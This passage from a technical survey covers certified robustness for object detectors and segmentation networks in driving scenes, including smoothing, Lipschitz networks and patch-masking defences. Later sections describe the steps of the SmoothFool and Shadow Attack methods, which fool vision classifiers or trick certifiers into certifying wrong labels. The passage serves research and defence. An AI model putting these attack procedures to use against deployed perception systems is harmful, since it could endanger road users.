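| Faster R-CNN | 50.5% | 29.9% | 1.5% |

Smoothing lowers YOLOv3's precision by a third before any attack, and very little of what remains is certified. Without the denoiser, the certified figure is 0.4%. The certified score is low partly because it is calculated using the largest number of false boxes that any perturbation could produce. Chiang and colleagues also attacked the smoothed detector and lowered its recall, the share of real objects it finds, by only 1.1%. They conclude that the bound is probably very loose. However, the attack was fairly weak, with 20 steps and five noisy samples to estimate each direction, so the smoothed detector may be less robust than it looked. They also say that the certified results are far below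 what real applications require.

### Interval bounds on the overlap

Bound propagation can produce the same kind of range for each edge without sampling. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) does this for an industrial case, a camera that helps an aircraft find its runway. The team works at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, and its 2025 paper on the method is called *VerifIoU*. They do not test on road scenes.

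One method for certifying boxes first uses a standard verifier to propagate a range of images through the network and return an interval for each of the four box coordinates. A second program then computes the lowest intersection over union (IoU) that boxes within these intervals can have. This second step needs care because verifiers are built for piecewise-linear functions, and IoU is a ratio of areas, which is not piecewise linear.

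The simple solution is to apply interval arithmetic to each part of the IoU formula. For the sign above, with edges that can move by 10 pixels, the shared area is at least 80 × 80 = 6,400 and the predicted box's area is at most 120 × 120 = 14,400. The two boxes' combined area is then at most 10,000 + 14,400 − 6,400 = 18,000, which gives a lowest IoU of 0.36. This is too pessimistic because no single box is both 80 and 120 pixels wide. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues prove that the IoU rises as any one coordinate approaches its true value and falls as it moves away, whatever the other three are. The minimum is therefore at one of the same 16 boxes that Chiang and colleagues check, and it is 0.64. With a threshold of 0.5, only the exact calculation certifies this box.

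The second step is exact, but it cannot tighten loose intervals from the first step, and the first step limits the size of the network. The runway network is much simpler than a car's detector. It has three convolutional layers and returns exactly one box, so it involves neither non-maximum suppression nor a variable number of objects. The test used 40 synthetic images of one airport in clear weather, each 256 by 256 pixels. It covered noise of at most half a level out of 255 per pixel value and uniform brightness changes of up to five levels.

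### Voting on two million pixels

For segmentation, smoothing can return to votes, one for each pixel. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, call their procedure SegCertify. It allows the network to abstain on individual pixels, so an unstable outline no longer spoils the certificate for the rest of the image:

1. Choose a candidate label for each pixel from a few noisy copies and count its votes on fresh ones, as for a classifier.
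2. Test, for each pixel, whether the candidate's true probability exceeds a fixed threshold τ.
3. Correct the tests for their number, and abstain on every pixel that fails.

Every pixel that passes has the same certified radius, R = σΦ⁻¹(τ), whether its candidate label wins every vote or just enough to pass. With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, R is 0.17.

The correction keeps the chance of even one false certificate in the whole image at or below 0.1%. The simplest version, Bonferroni's, divides the 0.1% by the number of pixels. With τ = 0.75, a single pixel tested alone would need 89 of 100 votes to pass. In an image of 2.1 million pixels, each test is allowed only about a one in two billion chance of a false certificate, and a pixel needs 98 votes. Fischer and colleagues mostly use Holm's version, which sorts the pixels by the strength of their evidence and loosens the requirement as more of them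 pass. Once four-fifths of the pixels have passed, the next one needs 97 votes. Both versions remain valid when neighbouring pixels err together, as they usually do.

At full resolution on Cityscapes, with 100 noisy copies of each image, SegCertify labels 88% of pixels correctly with a certificate of radius 0.17 and abstains on 11%. An ordinary network labels 97% correctly, without any guarantee. These percentages make the result look better than it is, because roads, buildings and sky cover most of a street scene. Mean IoU, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions and weights all classes equally, drops from 0.81 to 0.59. Most of this loss comes from training the network on noisy images, which by itself lowers mean IoU to 0.57.

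Larger radii need more noise. With σ = 0.5, certified accuracy at full resolution falls to 34%. Fischer and colleagues raise it by shrinking each noisy image to a quarter of its width and height before segmentation, which averages out some of the noise. With 500 copies, they reach 77% at radius 0.82, but shrinking loses some fine detail, and the mean IoU is 0.38. One image takes 93 seconds at full resolution and 230 seconds with shrinking and 500 copies.

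### Coarser labels instead of abstentions

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*, found that in Cityscapes, SegCertify abstained on 19% of pixels at boundaries between objects, where a car's software most needs an answer, compared with 5% elsewhere. The votes on an unstable pixel are often split between related classes, such as car and truck. Knowing that something is a vehicle is still very useful to a planner, even if the exact kind is uncertain.

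AdaptiveCertify arranges the 19 Cityscapes classes in a tree, in which "bus" belongs to "vehicle" and "vehicle" to "dynamic obstacle". It uses the first few noisy copies to measure how far apart each pixel's two leading classes are. If they are close, it moves the pixel up the tree, so that, for example, a vote for any type of vehicle counts as a vote for "vehicle". It then uses fresh copies for the votes that determine certification.

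At radius 0.34, this reduces abstentions on Cityscapes from 26% to 15%, and at radius 0.82 from 39% to 28%. But a method could avoid abstaining by labeling everything an obstacle, so Anani and colleagues also use a score that gives less credit to vaguer labels. For example, a correct label that covers four of the 19 classes gets about half the credit of an exact one. At radius 0.34, this score rises only from 0.41 to 0.44. The method mostly replaces abstentions with vague labels, which are useful for deciding whether to brake but not for predicting how a truck will turn.

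### One perturbation for all pixels

SegCertify counts the pixels whose labels an attacker could not change if each pixel were the only target. But the attacker has to change all the labels with the same perturbed image. A perturbation that changes the label of a pedestrian on the left may do nothing to a sign on the right, so the attacker must divide a limited budget between them. A collective certificate accounts for this by bounding the number of labels that any one perturbation can change.

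A collective calculation gains nothing when the noise is equal everywhere, because each pixel's certificate is then a ball that does not depend on where in the image the perturbation lies. In *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022) therefore divide the image into a grid and vary the noise between cells. To label the pixels in one cell, they add little noise to that cell and more to distant ones. This suits networks that label a pixel mainly from its surroundings. The resulting certificate allows large changes far from the pixel but only small ones nearby.

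Take an image with two cells, noise of 0.15 in the cell whose pixels are being labelled and 1.0 in the other, and one pixel in each cell whose label wins 84% of the votes. If a and b are the ℓ2 norms of the perturbation in the two cells, the label in the first cell is safe as long as

a²/0.15² + b²/1.0² < 1.

A perturbation of norm 0.15 confined to the first cell might change its label, and the same is true of the second cell. Counting the pixels separately therefore certifies neither label from 0.15 upward. But changing both labels requires a norm of at least 0.15 in each cell, or about 0.21 in total, so between 0.15 and 0.21 at least one label cannot change. For real images, Schuchardt and colleagues use linear programming to find the worst division of the perturbation budget. In one experiment on Pascal VOC, a set of ordinary photographs, the separate count certified nothing beyond a radius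 of 0.45, while the collective count reached 1.15.

Localized smoothing needs more samples because each cell needs its own noise, so a grid of three by five cells takes 15 times as many noisy images. When Schuchardt and colleagues gave SegCertify the same total of 153,600 images, it did better than localized smoothing over most of the range, and localized smoothing kept its lead only among some of the most accurate models. On Cityscapes, localized smoothing takes 1,204 seconds (about 20 minutes) per image.

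### Pixel certificates from a single run

*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, December 2025) used Lipschitz networks to compute a collective certificate much faster. It rebuilt DeepLabV3, a common segmentation network, from layers that never increase the distance between two inputs. Each pixel's radius then follows from its margin, as for a classifier.

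The Lipschitz constant limits the combined change in all pixels' scores. Because the ℓ2 norm adds squares, an attacker with budget ε can change the labels of a group of pixels only if their squared radii sum to at most ε². To find the largest possible group, the program sorts the pixels from smallest radius to largest and adds up the squared radii until the sum exceeds ε². If every pixel had a radius of 0.001, a budget of 0.1 could change at most (0.1/0.001)² = 10,000 labels, about 1% of a 1,024 by 1,024 image. If each pixel were considered separately, none would be certified at that budget.

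Massena and colleagues compared the method with SegCertify on Cityscapes images of this size, counting abstentions as errors.

| Method | ℓ2 radius | Certified pixel accuracy | Runs of the network | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz network | 0.10 | 81.8% | 1 | About 0.1 s |
| SegCertify | 0.10 | 83.1% | 80 | 62 s |
| Lipschitz network | 0.17 | 77.3% | 1 | About 0.1 s |
| SegCertify | 0.17 | 84.8% | 120 | 63 s |

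SegCertify does slightly better at the larger radius than at the smaller one because it used more noisy copies there. Its figures come from 100 images, while the Lipschitz network's come from the whole test set. SegCertify is more accurate in both comparisons, but the Lipschitz network is about 600 times faster and its guarantee is deterministic. The Lipschitz network takes a tenth of a second, in which a car at 50 km/h covers 1.4 metres. That is close to the speed driving requires, although Massena and colleagues measured it on an A100, a data-centre graphics card.

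SegCertify also identifies which pixels are stable, while the collective certificate only limits how many labels can change in total, not which ones. In the example above, the 10,000 labels could include every pixel of a distant pedestrian. The collective bound can also be calculated for any chosen group of pixels, such as those of one object, but the guarantee is then much weaker. Massena and colleagues applied it to medical images in which the network has to outline a polyp. Even at a budget of 0.1, they could guarantee only that an attack would not make the network miss more than 61% of the polyp's pixels. For a pedestrian, such a figure would be more informative than the accuracy over the whole street.

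### A sturdier detector without a certificate

Nobody has yet turned a Lipschitz network into a certified detector. In *LipSSD* (July 2026), Lébé, Prudent and colleagues apply the same kind of layers to SSD, a detector that finds all its boxes in one pass, but they state that the result is not certified. They measure its robustness by running six attacks with full knowledge of the network on KITTI, a set of street scenes with cars, cyclists and pedestrians. The scores are average precision, averaged over the three classes.

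| Detector | No attack | Worst of six attacks, ℓ2 budget 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SSD | 79.8% | 20.9% |
| LipSSD | 76.8% | 65.3% |

That is a large gain for a three-point drop in precision on clean images, and the finished detector runs as fast as the original. On Pascal VOC, which has 20 classes, precision on clean images fell much further, from 78.7% to 56.6%.

The 65.3% is an upper bound because a better attack could lower it, whereas the 4.2% that Chiang and colleagues certify for YOLOv3 is a lower bound. The two numbers come from different datasets and radii, so comparing them directly would mean little.

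In LipSSD, Lébé and colleagues constrain the layers that extract features and the part that scores classes. They leave the part that computes box coordinates unconstrained because it is an open question how well Lipschitz networks can predict continuous values. Without a known Lipschitz constant for that part, there is no proven limit on how far a box can move. Even with one, the limit would apply to the candidate boxes before non-maximum suppression, and a small change in scores can decide which candidate survives. A proof would therefore have to cover every candidate that could survive. The formal proofs that Lébé and colleagues review avoid most of this difficulty by addressing small problems. For instance, a 2025 detector by Nirala and Sarkar again looks for runways, in crops of 128 by 128 pixels.

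### The perturbation is still small

These extensions do not change the assumption about the disturbance. Median smoothing, SegCertify, AdaptiveCertify and the Lipschitz network all cover perturbations up to a small ℓ2 norm. Localized smoothing accounts for where the perturbation lies, but still limits its total size by an ℓ2 norm. The runway proofs cover tiny independent changes to each pixel and uniform changes in brightness and contrast. All of these methods also assume that the disturbance leaves the true boxes and labels unchanged.

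For smooth changes, this assumption is more restrictive in whole frames than in cropped signs. Darkening every colour value in a 64-by-64-pixel picture of a sign by one level out of 255 produces a change with an ℓ2 norm of 0.43. In a Cityscapes image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the same invisible darkening has a norm of about 7, which is about 40 times the radius of 0.17 at which Massena and colleagues compare the methods.

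The method for handling many outputs does not depend on the ℓ2 norm. Fischer and colleagues point out that SegCertify also works with other random changes, such as rotations by a random angle, provided that a matching theorem exists for a single label. The guarantee for the pixel labels then covers the same set of perturbations as that theorem.

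## What can be proved against stickers and patches?

Even a small sticker on a stop sign is too large a change for the norm-based certificates to cover. In a 64-by-64-pixel colour picture of the sign, with pixel values from 0 to 1, turning one pixel from white to black changes three colour values by 1 each. The ℓ2 norm of that change is 1.73, which is more than the radius of 1.16 in the earlier smoothing example. A black sticker of 9 by 9 pixels on a white background covers 2% of the picture, and the change it makes has a norm of 15.6.

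Certificates against patches assume that the attacker can change only one region of the image but can put anything inside it. The attacker chooses the region from a declared set, such as all squares that fill 1% of the image. This suits physical attacks, because anyone can print a patch and stick it to a sign. Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, note that the usual norm-bounded attacks have to alter the whole image, which is difficult in the physical world. The assumption also gives the attacker more freedom than a real patch allows, since no printer can produce every pixel value in every light. Because any content is allowed, the proofs cover a patch with a smooth texture or a picture from a generator, as long as it stays inside the region.

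Most of the proofs rely on masks. Let x′ be the patched image, x the clean one and m a mask that blacks out the whole patch. Then

x′ ⊙ m = x ⊙ m,

where ⊙ multiplies the images pixel by pixel and m is 0 under the mask and 1 elsewhere. The two masked images are identical, so the attacker has no influence on what a network computes from them. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, however, and has to try many masks and combine the results safely.

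### Blacking out half the frame

Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, apply this to hiding attacks, in which a patch makes a detector miss an object. Their method works with any ordinary detector:

1. Draw 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image, evenly spaced. For each line, black out everything on one side, then everything on the other. This gives 120 masked copies.
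2. Run the detector on the original image and on every copy.
3. Drop a box found in a masked copy if a box with the same label from the original image covers more than 60% of it.
4. Merge the remaining boxes that overlap heavily, and output them together with the boxes from the original image.

On a clean image, the third step removes nearly all the extra boxes, so the output is almost the same as the ordinary detector's. If a patch hides a car in the original image, the detector draws no box there, so the third step keeps the boxes from the masked copies and the car reappears in the output. The lines are the same whatever the size or shape of the patch.

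Suppose a frame is 930 pixels wide and 620 high, so there is a vertical line every 30 pixels. A car fills columns 400 to 600, and someone sticks a 76-by-76-pixel patch, 1% of the frame, on the car's right end, in columns 520 to 596. The line at column 510 is to the left of the patch, so blacking out everything to the right of that line removes the patch and leaves 55% of the car visible. The detector then draws a box around the visible part.

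The attacker can't change this box but can still try to have it deleted, by making the detector find some other "car" in the original image. To delete the box, the other one has to cover more than 60% of it, and the other one then stays in the output. If b is the box from the masked copy and t is the car's true box, the share of the car that some output box must cover is therefore more than

(0.6 × area of b − area of b outside t) / area of t.

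Here b lies entirely inside t, so the share is 0.6 × 55%, or 33%. Merging boxes is harmless because it can only enlarge them.

To certify the car, a program repeats this calculation for every position the patch could take and refuses the certificate if any position fails. If the patch sits in the middle of the car, in columns 462 to 538, the best masked copy shows only the last 60 columns, or 30% of the car, which may be too little for the detector to recognize it.

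### A weaker promise and a comparison

The earlier method of Xiang and Mittal guarantees only that the system will detect part of the object or raise an alert. It runs an ordinary detector alongside a robust classifier that estimates whether there is an object at each location in the image. If the classifier finds an object that none of the detector's boxes accounts for, the system raises an alert. The classifier is robust because each of its features depends on only a small window of the image. For example, if the windows are 33 pixels wide and start 8 pixels apart, a patch 32 pixels wide can corrupt at most 8 features along each axis, and the classifier combines features in a way that limits how much those few can change its output.

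Xiang and colleagues compare ObjectSeeker and DetectorGuard by certified recall, the share of real objects for which the guarantee holds. The patch is a square covering 1% of the image. DetectorGuard can't guarantee the label, so the comparison ignores labels. In each cell, ObjectSeeker's result comes first.

| Images and base detector | Patch far from the object | Patch close to it | Patch on it |
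|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, YOLOR | 82.6% / 24.2% | 49.0% / 8.3% | 10.3% / 0.7% |
| Pascal VOC, Swin | 70.8% / 31.2% | 58.0% / 23.0% | 26.9% / 10.4% |
| COCO, YOLOR | 44.6% / 13.7% | 31.8% / 8.0% | 18.1% / 3.0% |

The gains are about 10 to 40 percentage points on VOC and COCO, and 58 points for distant patches on KITTI's street scenes. Average precision on clean images falls by about one point, or by 0.2 points for YOLOR on KITTI.

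The right-hand column matters most for a sticker on a sign, and its numbers are by far the lowest. This is partly unavoidable, because nearly half the objects in COCO are smaller than the patch, and no detector can find an object that the patch covers completely.

The figures in the left-hand column look better than they are, because the certificate accepts a box that touches any part of the object, while an ordinary detection counts only if its IoU with the true box is above 0.5. This is why Xiang and colleagues can certify 82.6% with detectors set to find 80% of objects on clean KITTI images. Even a box around the entire frame would satisfy the certificate, though it would not tell a planner where the car is. Xiang and colleagues point out that anyone can turn a system that raises alerts into one that "always detects" by replacing each alert with frame-sized boxes of every class.

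Another version guarantees an IoU above 0.5, but only for patches far from the object. It certifies 48.3% of objects on VOC and 37.8% on COCO.

The method also assumes a single patch. To handle two patches, Xiang and colleagues use every pair of masks. On 200 VOC images with two patches of 0.5% each, they report a certified recall of 5.1% when the patches may lie on the object. They checked only one in 2,500 pairs of patch positions because there are so many, so this figure is an estimate and doesn't prove anything about the pairs they skipped.

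Running a detector on 120 extra images is slow, although these copies can be processed in parallel. Xiang and colleagues reach 25 frames a second with 10 lines in each direction, smaller images and eight graphics cards.

### Warnings for altered labels

For classifiers, masks can support two guarantees. Certified recovery means the label stays the same for every allowed patch, while certified detection means the system raises a warning whenever a patch changes the label.

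Certified detection needs a set of masks such that every possible patch fits completely under at least one of them. If the classifier outputs "stop" for the clean sign and for every masked copy of it, any patch that changes the output is guaranteed to be detected. For example, if a patch changes the output to a speed limit, one of the masks hides the patch, and the classifier still outputs "stop" for that masked copy. The system issues a warning because the two outputs differ.

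This guarantee ensures a warning whenever a patch changes the label, but a patch can also trigger a warning without doing so. This can happen when the patch fails to fool the classifier on the full image but changes its prediction on one masked copy. If a car stops at every warning, an attacker can stop it with a sticker that leaves the label unchanged.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *CrossCert*, reduce this problem by running two recovery methods and comparing their answers. One is PatchCleanser, which applies masks in pairs. The other shows the classifier many small pieces of the image and takes a vote. If a patch can touch at most 20 pieces, it can take 20 votes from "stop" and give them to another label, so a lead of more than 40 votes is safe. CrossCert returns PatchCleanser's label and warns if the vote disagrees. (It also warns when PatchCleanser has to fall back on a simple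 majority.)

If both methods certify "stop", no allowed patch can change the label or trigger a warning, a property that Zhou and colleagues call unwavering. If only the vote certifies "stop", a patch may still fool PatchCleanser, but the two labels then differ and the system issues a warning. CrossCert can also certify some images for which neither method has a certificate. For each method, it lists the wrong labels that a patch in each position could produce. If no label appears for the same position in both lists, no patch can make both methods give the same wrong label.

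On ImageNet, with a patch of 2% of the image, CrossCert classifies 81.8% of images correctly. It certifies detection for 63.2% of images and the unwavering property for 39.5%. So on roughly a quarter of images, an attacker can't change the label unnoticed but may be able to cause an alarm. ViP, an older method, certifies detection for 74.0% of images but doesn't protect against needless alarms.

Work from 2025 and 2026 extends these guarantees in different directions, so there isn't one strongest result. *CertMask* (2025) proves geometrically that its set of masks covers every patch position. It claims higher accuracy than earlier certified defences, on clean images and under attack, with computation that grows only linearly. It leaves patches of unknown size to future work, though ObjectSeeker's lines already handle them. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning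 Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends certified detection to images that the classifier gets wrong and to images whose masked copies disagree. This matters because the simpler proof fails if even one mask hides an essential part of a sign. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) certifies classifiers that return several labels for one image, which is closer to a street scene but still doesn't give the objects' positions.

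Most of these certificates describe a test set and can't be checked on the road. To certify an object, Xiang and colleagues need the clean image, the object's true bounding box and the size of the patch. The car has none of these, so although it runs the masking defence on every frame, it can't determine whether the sign ahead is among the 10.3%. *MRCert* (2026) addresses certification after deployment, for images that already carry a patch.

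### Tests in place of a proof

*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence designed to run fast enough for driving, but without a proof of robustness. The system uses random noise to generate up to ten variants of a detector for each frame. Each variant is also built to take input whose pixels are shuffled within small blocks, in a different way for each variant. A patch that hides a sign from one variant tends not to hide it from the others, and the attacker can't know which variants the car will use next.

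One mode, AdROD-I, runs all ten variants on every frame and processes 5.4 frames a second on a small computer for vehicles. AdROD-II runs only the ordinary detector until a tracked object suddenly disappears for three frames. It processes 68.7 frames a second in normal driving and an average of 13.9 under attack.

Wu and colleagues stuck a printed patch on a stop sign and drove a camera towards it from 20 metres away. Between 8 and 4 metres, the patch defeated the undefended detector in every frame. Averaged over the whole approach, it succeeded in 2.5% of frames against AdROD-I and 5.8% against AdROD-II. Both defences did much worse in a separate vehicle test with a wide-angle camera, where the more effective of two patches succeeded in 31% of frames against AdROD-I and 34.5% against AdROD-II.

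The most successful adaptive attack tested, which used everything about the system except the random noise, reached 25.7%, compared with 19.5% for a patch designed against the ordinary detector. This is good evidence that the defence is hard to beat, but a better attack could still raise the figure.

The same tests include ObjectSeeker, which took 96.6 times as long to run as the ordinary detector. Three of the four patches on stop signs succeeded against it in 60% to 76% of images, while all four succeeded against AdROD-I in less than 22%. These results are consistent with ObjectSeeker's proof because the patches lay on the signs, where it certifies few objects, and because Wu and colleagues count a badly placed box as a successful attack, although ObjectSeeker's certificate allows such boxes.

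The fourth patch had a smooth texture. A filter that detects sharp gradients raised its success rate from 37.5% of images with no defence to 41.4%. Masking doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't depend on recognizing the patch.

### When no mask leaves a clean copy

Masks stop working when a disturbance covers the whole object, because removing the disturbance also removes the object. Wu and colleagues tested translucent overlays that cover an entire stop sign. AdROD did better than the other defences up to an opacity of 30%, but every detector performed worse beyond that.

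If haze or a soft shadow covers the whole frame, the equation x′ ⊙ m = x ⊙ m fails for every mask that leaves anything visible. ObjectSeeker's certification program then finds no mask that covers all the altered pixels, so it issues no certificate. The warning system for classifiers fails more dangerously, because every masked copy contains altered pixels. The copies may all get the same wrong label, in which case no alarm sounds. Voting offers no protection either, since the disturbance alters every piece of the image.

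ObjectSeeker can fail to remove even a disturbance that covers a small area. A cable's thin shadow running between opposite corners of the frame has pixels on both sides of every line ObjectSeeker uses, so blacking out either side leaves part of the shadow visible.

Whether a patch certificate covers a disturbance does not depend on the disturbance's strength. Darkening the whole frame by one level out of 255 falls outside every patch certificate, although a norm-based certificate may cover it in a small image.

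## Why do smooth perturbations escape norm-based certificates?

A norm-based certificate covers an even darkening of the whole image only if the darkening is very slight, and the limit gets stricter as the image gets larger. If every colour value in an image with n such values shifts by s levels out of 255, the ℓ2 norm of the change is

‖δ‖₂ = (s/255) · √n.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Shifting all of them by 10 levels out of 255 looks like a slightly different camera exposure, but the change has an L2 norm of 15.2 (√150,528 × 10/255) and a total variation of zero.

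With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies, randomized smoothing can't certify a radius above about 1.9, even if every copy gets the same label. That covers very little darkening:

| Colour image | ℓ2 norm of a uniform shift of 10 levels | Largest uniform shift inside a radius of 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 by 64 pixels | 4.3 | 4.4 levels |
| 224 by 224 pixels | 15.2 | 1.25 levels |
| 2,048 by 1,024 pixels | 98.4 | 0.19 levels |

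The certificate holds for every change inside the radius, whether smooth or not. A uniform shift of one level on the 224-by-224 image has a norm of 1.5, so a certificate of radius 1.9 covers it. Smooth changes can escape the certificate because they can have a large norm and still look mild. Suppose haze brightens the same image by an amount that rises evenly from zero at the left edge to 20 levels at the right. The difference between neighbouring pixels changes by less than a tenth of a level, but the norm of the whole change is 17.6, so the certificate does not cover it.

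The bottom row of the table is a little too pessimistic, because larger images also tolerate more noise. Shrinking the frame to a quarter of its width and height, as Fischer and colleagues do, can cut the noise's standard deviation to about a quarter, so σ and the maximum radius can rise about fourfold. This raises the shift that the certificate covers from 0.19 to about 0.77 levels, which is still invisible.

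Certificates in the ℓ∞ norm don't depend on image size in this way. A certificate for 8 levels covers every uniform shift of up to 8 levels in an image of any size. But it doesn't cover a shift of 10 levels, and the best certified accuracy Li and colleagues recorded for 8 levels was 40%, on the tiny images of CIFAR-10.

A much larger radius would not solve the problem either. Certifying a radius of 15.2 with 100,000 copies would take noise with a standard deviation σ of about 4, or four times the range from black to white. The larger ball would also contain changes that ought to alter the label. In a 64-by-64 picture of a speed-limit sign, a shift of 10 levels has about the same norm as changing 25 pixels by half the brightness range, which is roughly enough to close the gaps that distinguish a small 3 from an 8. A classifier stable over the whole ball would have to ignore both changes.

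### Searching for the smallest smooth perturbation

The arithmetic shows that many mild-looking changes are outside the certified ball, but not that they change the label. Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues (2019), in *SmoothFool*, present an attack that looks for a smooth perturbation of roughly the smallest possible norm. For an image x, it works as follows:

1. Use an existing attack, DeepFool, to find a nearby image x_p where the label flips.
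2. Compute w, the direction at right angles to the decision boundary at x_p.
3. Blur w with a Gaussian filter of width σ_g to obtain a smooth direction w̃.
4. Treat the boundary as flat and move the image along w̃ until it gets there. The perturbation is r = [w·(x_p − x) / (w·w̃)] w̃.
5. If the label hasn't changed, because the real boundary is curved, repeat from the new image.

The fourth step often pushes pixel values below black or above white. Clipping each pixel separately would put sharp edges back into the perturbation, so the attack spreads the correction over the surrounding pixels with the same blur.

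The formula also explains why smooth perturbations tend to be large. If d is the distance from the image to the boundary and θ is the angle between w and w̃, the smooth perturbation has length d / cos θ. In ordinary networks w looks like fine noise, so blurring it changes its direction a lot. If the angle is 80 degrees, the smooth perturbation must be almost six times as long as the shortest one.

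A certified radius R is a lower bound on d, the distance in the worst direction. It doesn't account for the extra distance in smooth directions, where the classifier may be stable far beyond R. The margin beyond R is much smaller in the worst direction. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) cites an experiment in which Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with perturbations of any shape. The attacks succeeded with probability 17% when the norm was limited to 1.5R and 53% when it was limited to 2R. A uniform shift with norm 2R is as far outside the certificate as the largest of those attacks, but may well be harmless.

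Dabouei and colleagues tested SmoothFool on 10,000 ImageNet photographs with five networks. With a light blur (σ_g = 2), it changed the label of more than 99.9% of the images that the networks had classified correctly. Its perturbations had an average ℓ2 norm between 0.35 and 0.58, depending on the network, compared with 0.25 to 0.32 for DeepFool. Fine detail that a slight blur would remove made up 66% to 87% of the energy (squared norm) of DeepFool's perturbations, but about 4% to 5% of SmoothFool's. Smoothness increased the norm more on CIFAR-10, from about 0.2 to 1.6.

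None of these networks had a certificate. A certificate of radius 1 would have covered the ImageNet perturbations, so making a perturbation slightly smooth is not enough to escape. (The same attack on a certified network would need larger perturbations, since the boundary would be further away.)

Very smooth perturbations are more like haze or a tinted lens. On CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide, SmoothFool still changed half the labels at a σ_g of about 33. A blur that wide leaves little more than a constant shift in each colour channel. Dabouei and colleagues conclude that a carefully chosen tint can fool the classifier on half the images.

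The attack's success rate varies widely between classes. At σ_g = 100, it fooled one network on 52% of birds, 22% of trucks and 6.5% of cars. On a second network, dogs were the most vulnerable class. A sign classifier could likewise be robust on average but weak on stop signs, and the weak class might change when the manufacturer changes the network.

Adversarial training protected much less against smooth perturbations than against others. A CIFAR-10 network trained on the usual noisy attacks was fooled by 12.3% of DeepFool's perturbations but by 72.8% of SmoothFool's at σ_g = 5. This comparison favours SmoothFool, because the attacks were made without knowledge of the defence and smoother perturbations are larger. But training on SmoothFool's perturbations didn't solve the problem. A network trained on them at σ_g = 1 was fooled by only 11.5% at that setting, but by 53.4% at σ_g = 5.

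In another experiment, Dabouei and colleagues computed a single pattern to add to every image, keeping the same limit on its largest pixel change (its ℓ∞ size) with and without smoothing. The pattern fooled one ImageNet network on 78.3% of images without smoothing and on 84.5% with σ_g = 10. Smoothness therefore helped the attack slightly, though on three of the four other networks tested the gain peaked at σ_g = 5 and then shrank a little.

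### Certifying the wrong label

SmoothFool stops once the label changes, which leaves the image close to the decision boundary. The certified radius there is near zero, so a system that checks certificates would probably flag the image for inspection, as *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out. The Shadow Attack of Ghiasi and colleagues avoids this by moving the image deep into the region of a wrong label, where the classifier issues a certificate with a sizeable radius. Despite its name, the attack changes pixels in an image file and does not use physical shadows.

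The attack searches for a perturbation δ and a wrong label y′ that minimize

L(x + δ, y′) + λ_c C(δ) + λ_tv TV(δ) + λ_s D(δ).

The weights λ set how much each penalty counts. The terms are:

- L is the average loss for the wrong label over 400 noisy copies of the altered image. It is low if the network confidently returns y′ for nearly all of them. Randomized smoothing certifies by counting votes on the same kind of copies, so a low L gives both a wrong label and a large radius.
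- TV is based on total variation and penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels of δ.
- C squares the average absolute change in each colour channel and adds up the three results, which limits the constant shifts that TV ignores.
- D penalizes differences between the changes to red, green and blue. If it is small, the perturbation makes pixels lighter or darker without changing their hue. A simpler version of the attack uses one grey pattern for all three channels, which makes D zero.

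The formula sets no limit on the norm. For the uniform shift of 10 levels, TV and D are zero and C is about 0.005. With λ_c = 1, the weight in the main experiments, that penalty about equals the gain from raising the wrong label's probability from 90% to 90.4%. A checkerboard of plus and minus 10 levels has the same ℓ2 norm and the same C, but neighbouring pixels differ by 20 levels everywhere, so the total-variation penalty also applies. The search therefore favours changes like soft shading.

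Ghiasi and colleagues attacked the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues. On images where the classifier didn't abstain, the full version of the attack always caused a wrong label, and the grey version did so 98.5% of the time. In one ImageNet example, the classifier labelled a black swan as a hook. The table compares the average certified radii of the attack images and of natural images, most of which were labelled correctly.

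| Images | σ | Natural images | Shadow Attack images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

At σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.47 corresponds to the classifier giving the same label to about 83% of an image's noisy copies, and a radius of 0.65 corresponds to about 90%. On CIFAR-10, the classifier therefore assigned wrong labels to attacked images more consistently than it assigned labels to untouched images.

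Ghiasi and colleagues claim in their preprint that the attack images have larger average radii in general, but their ImageNet results don't support this. The average radius barely rises at σ = 0.25 and falls by nearly 40% at the two higher noise levels. Part of the reason may be that they tried only ten of the 999 wrong labels for each photograph, because trying them all would have taken too much computation. On CIFAR-10 they could try all nine. A traffic-sign classifier with 43 classes is closer to CIFAR-10 in this respect, because an attacker can try all 42 wrong labels.

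Adding adversarial training to the smoothed classifier didn't prevent the attack. With this training, the average certified radius on CIFAR-10 was 0.60 for natural images and 0.65 for attack images, again at σ = 0.5.

### The same attack on bound propagation

CROWN-IBP shares this weakness with randomized smoothing. Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP, which certify labels against a limited change to every pixel value. Here L is the term that certified training uses to tighten the bounds, so the attack searches directly for images on which the verifier can prove that a wrong label is stable.

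A natural image counts as an error unless its label is both correct and certified, and an attack image counts as an error for the attacker unless its label is both wrong and certified. The table gives the average for each kind of error over each group of networks, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

| Allowed change | Networks | Error on natural images | Error of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
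| 2 levels | 9 small | 57.6% (52.5–60.7) | 53.9% (45.9–65.7) |
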